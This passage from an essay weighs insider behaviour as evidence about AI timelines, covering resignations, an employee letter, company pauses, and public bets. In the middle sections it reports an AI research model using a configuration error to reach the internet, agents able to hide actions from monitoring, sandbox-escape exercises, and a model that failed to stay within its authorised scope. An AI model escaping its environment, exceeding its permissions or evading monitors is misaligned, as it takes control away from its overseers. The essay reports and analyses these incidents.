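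The clearest recent case is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before he would have owned his shares. Other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably already owning their shares. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

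He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so talk of immensely powerful AI could still make him richer. But he also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably hurt those shares. Reputation is a better alternative explanation than money. His post had more than 115 million recorded views, and someone who wants a public career might value that attention more than the shares.

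Some of his other statements weakened his own story, which makes it less likely that he only wanted attention. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that people there sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

So he probably meant what he said, but his dates need separate support. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". The second claim reports what his colleagues think. His resignation shows that he took their view seriously, but it adds no new evidence that they are right.

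He also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If that is true, the companies' public statements understate their leaders' fears, whereas critics who suspect marketing would expect exaggeration. But outsiders mostly have only his word for this. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and kept his job, though speaking up may not have harmed Hubinger much. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to Hubinger's follow-up post.

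Scripps News also describes an open letter from July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", in which nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies urged the American government to regulate AI and slow it down. Each signer probably risked little money, because one signature among 1,400 hardly changes what a government does, though many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if the government agreed. Suppose an employee has $1 million in shares, a slowdown would halve their value, and her signature makes a slowdown more likely by one in 100,000. Signing costs her about $5 on average. She may also gain the approval of colleagues who have signed, or lose that of a manager who hasn't.

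The letter is good evidence that worry is common inside the companies, and weaker evidence about how much each person would sacrifice. It gives little information about when the signers expect AGI. Someone who expected it in 2070 would have little reason to ask for a slowdown in 2026, but someone who expected it in either 2029 or 2038 could sign.

### Companies that stopped, or asked others to

In September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

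A company that calls for everybody to slow down gives up little until everybody accepts. It might even benefit, because rules that hold back newcomers protect companies already near the front. The essay could also have repaired Anthropic's reputation after a bad week or reassured potential investors. Letting evaluators in is a more convincing sign of sincerity, since they may find something embarrassing. At OpenAI, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

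OpenAI went further and stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It had already paused part of its training for two weeks over the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training them on 1 October.

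The obvious alternative explanation is that OpenAI was responding to an incident, as a chemical plant stops production after a leak whatever its managers think about the industry's future. The length of the pause doesn't reveal the company's timeline either. Eleven days is 1.5% of the remaining time if its leaders expect AGI in two years, and about 0.1% if they expect it in 2050. A pause is therefore a greater sacrifice for people who expect AGI soon, but they also have more reason to fear a model that escapes.

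OpenAI's findings during the pause are more informative than the pause itself. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents discovered previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. Outsiders can check that without judging whether OpenAI is sincere, and it is directly relevant to what AI could do in 2026.

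Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company loses sales by giving up a release, but it also loses sales by releasing a product that ignores its instructions, and new regulation gives it a further reason to be careful. The decision suggests that OpenAI took the test results seriously, but it is hard to infer a date for AGI from it, especially since a company can delay a release and continue its research.

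### Claims that progress is slower

Leaders of AI companies usually gain when progress sounds fast, as Taylor assumes in the argument about funding. So when one of them says progress is slower than expected, the statement deserves more weight than it would coming from a sceptic.

Anthropic has reported that it found no sustained doubling of the pace of its own research. A company that wanted investors to believe AI was about to improve itself rapidly would have preferred to find one. But a company could have other reasons to publish such a result, since a confirmed doubling could bring stricter safety measures and more attention from regulators, and a company that may sell shares to the public risks lawsuits if it exaggerates. The finding is also compatible with a large speedup. If research went 60% faster, a company would do 16 months of work in 10 and could still truthfully report that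 its pace hadn't doubled. So the result is evidence against the most dramatic claims about the present, but much weaker evidence against early dates in general.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told his staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He had less reason to please investors than he would when speaking publicly, but he could have had other motives, such as explaining a missed target or getting employees to work harder. He may also have been judging mainly by Meta's agents. And if he had expected agents to replace most of his programmers by 2026, they could have disappointed him while still improving quickly.

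Both claims concern what has happened so far inside one company. They make it harder to believe that everyone who profits from AI plays up how fast it is progressing. A forecaster who has relied on the companies' more excited statements should probably move her date a little later in light of these claims.

### Bets

A bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong, and the odds show roughly how confident she is. Public bets on AI are rarer than public arguments about it, and most are small. The table gives three well-known ones. The last column shows the chance of winning at which the optimist about AI progress would expect to break even financially.

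| Year | Expected more from AI | Expected less | Terms | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Ray Kurzweil | Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur | $10,000 each on whether a computer will pass Turing's test by 2029 | 50% |
| 2017 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Bryan Caplan, an economist | Caplan paid $100 at once; Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030 | Depends on interest rates |
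| 2024 | Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | Gary Marcus | Brundage risks $20,000 against $2,000 that AI will manage at least 8 of 10 hard tasks by the end of 2027 | 91% |

In the first and third bets the money goes to charity, so the loser's main penalty may be embarrassment. That is still a penalty for Kurzweil and Marcus, because they are known for the opinions they bet on. Brundage accepted odds that make sense only for someone who was very confident or didn't mind giving away $20,000. Taelin's offer of up to 100k on his own company was larger than any of these bets.

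Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. The bet is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he doesn't have to repay if everyone is dead. If he could have earned 5% a year above inflation on the $100, he would break even with a 6% chance of doom by 2030. If he could have earned 2%, he would need a 35% chance. Nobody can infer his estimate from the terms, and someone who simply needed cash might have accepted them too.

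The same difficulty gives believers in early upheaval a good reason to refuse ordinary bets. Suppose that someone gives AGI by 2030 a probability p, and thinks that a dollar after AGI will be worth only v times as much to her as a dollar without it. It may be worth less because AI has made everything cheap, because the financial system has collapsed, or because she is dead. She should accept a bet at even odds only if

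pv > 1 − p

If she is 60% confident and v is 0.5, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.40, so she should decline the bet even though she expects to win it. If she is 80% confident, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.20, so she should accept. Someone who claims to be 95% sure and still turns down even odds would have to expect money to be worth only about a twentieth of what it is worth to her now. A refusal is therefore weak evidence against a claim of moderate confidence, but stronger evidence against a claim of high confidence.

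Sceptics can avoid the problem by betting on earlier signs, since money would still be useful when most such bets came due. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user has offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or what they supposedly imply, and suggested unemployment, economic growth and energy consumption as subjects. People on both sides can still have mundane reasons for declining. The stakes may be tied up for years, the wording may lead to a dispute, and someone who owns shares in AI companies already has much more money staked on AI.

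Many people have more at stake in their own plans than in any wager. Elmore reports that people who come to her for career advice treat a doctorate as ruled out, and that some drop projects that would be most useful in 2029 to look for faster ones. Smith hears people say there is no point in saving for retirement. These are anecdotes, and someone who never wanted a doctorate may be using timelines as an excuse. But anyone who has actually stopped saving for old age stands to lose far more from a mistaken timeline than Kurzweil or Brundage does. Elmore thinks some of these people also misread their own forecasts by treating a median as a deadline. Someone whose median for AGI is 2030 gives a 50% chance that it will arrive later, in which case she will still need a job and perhaps a pension.
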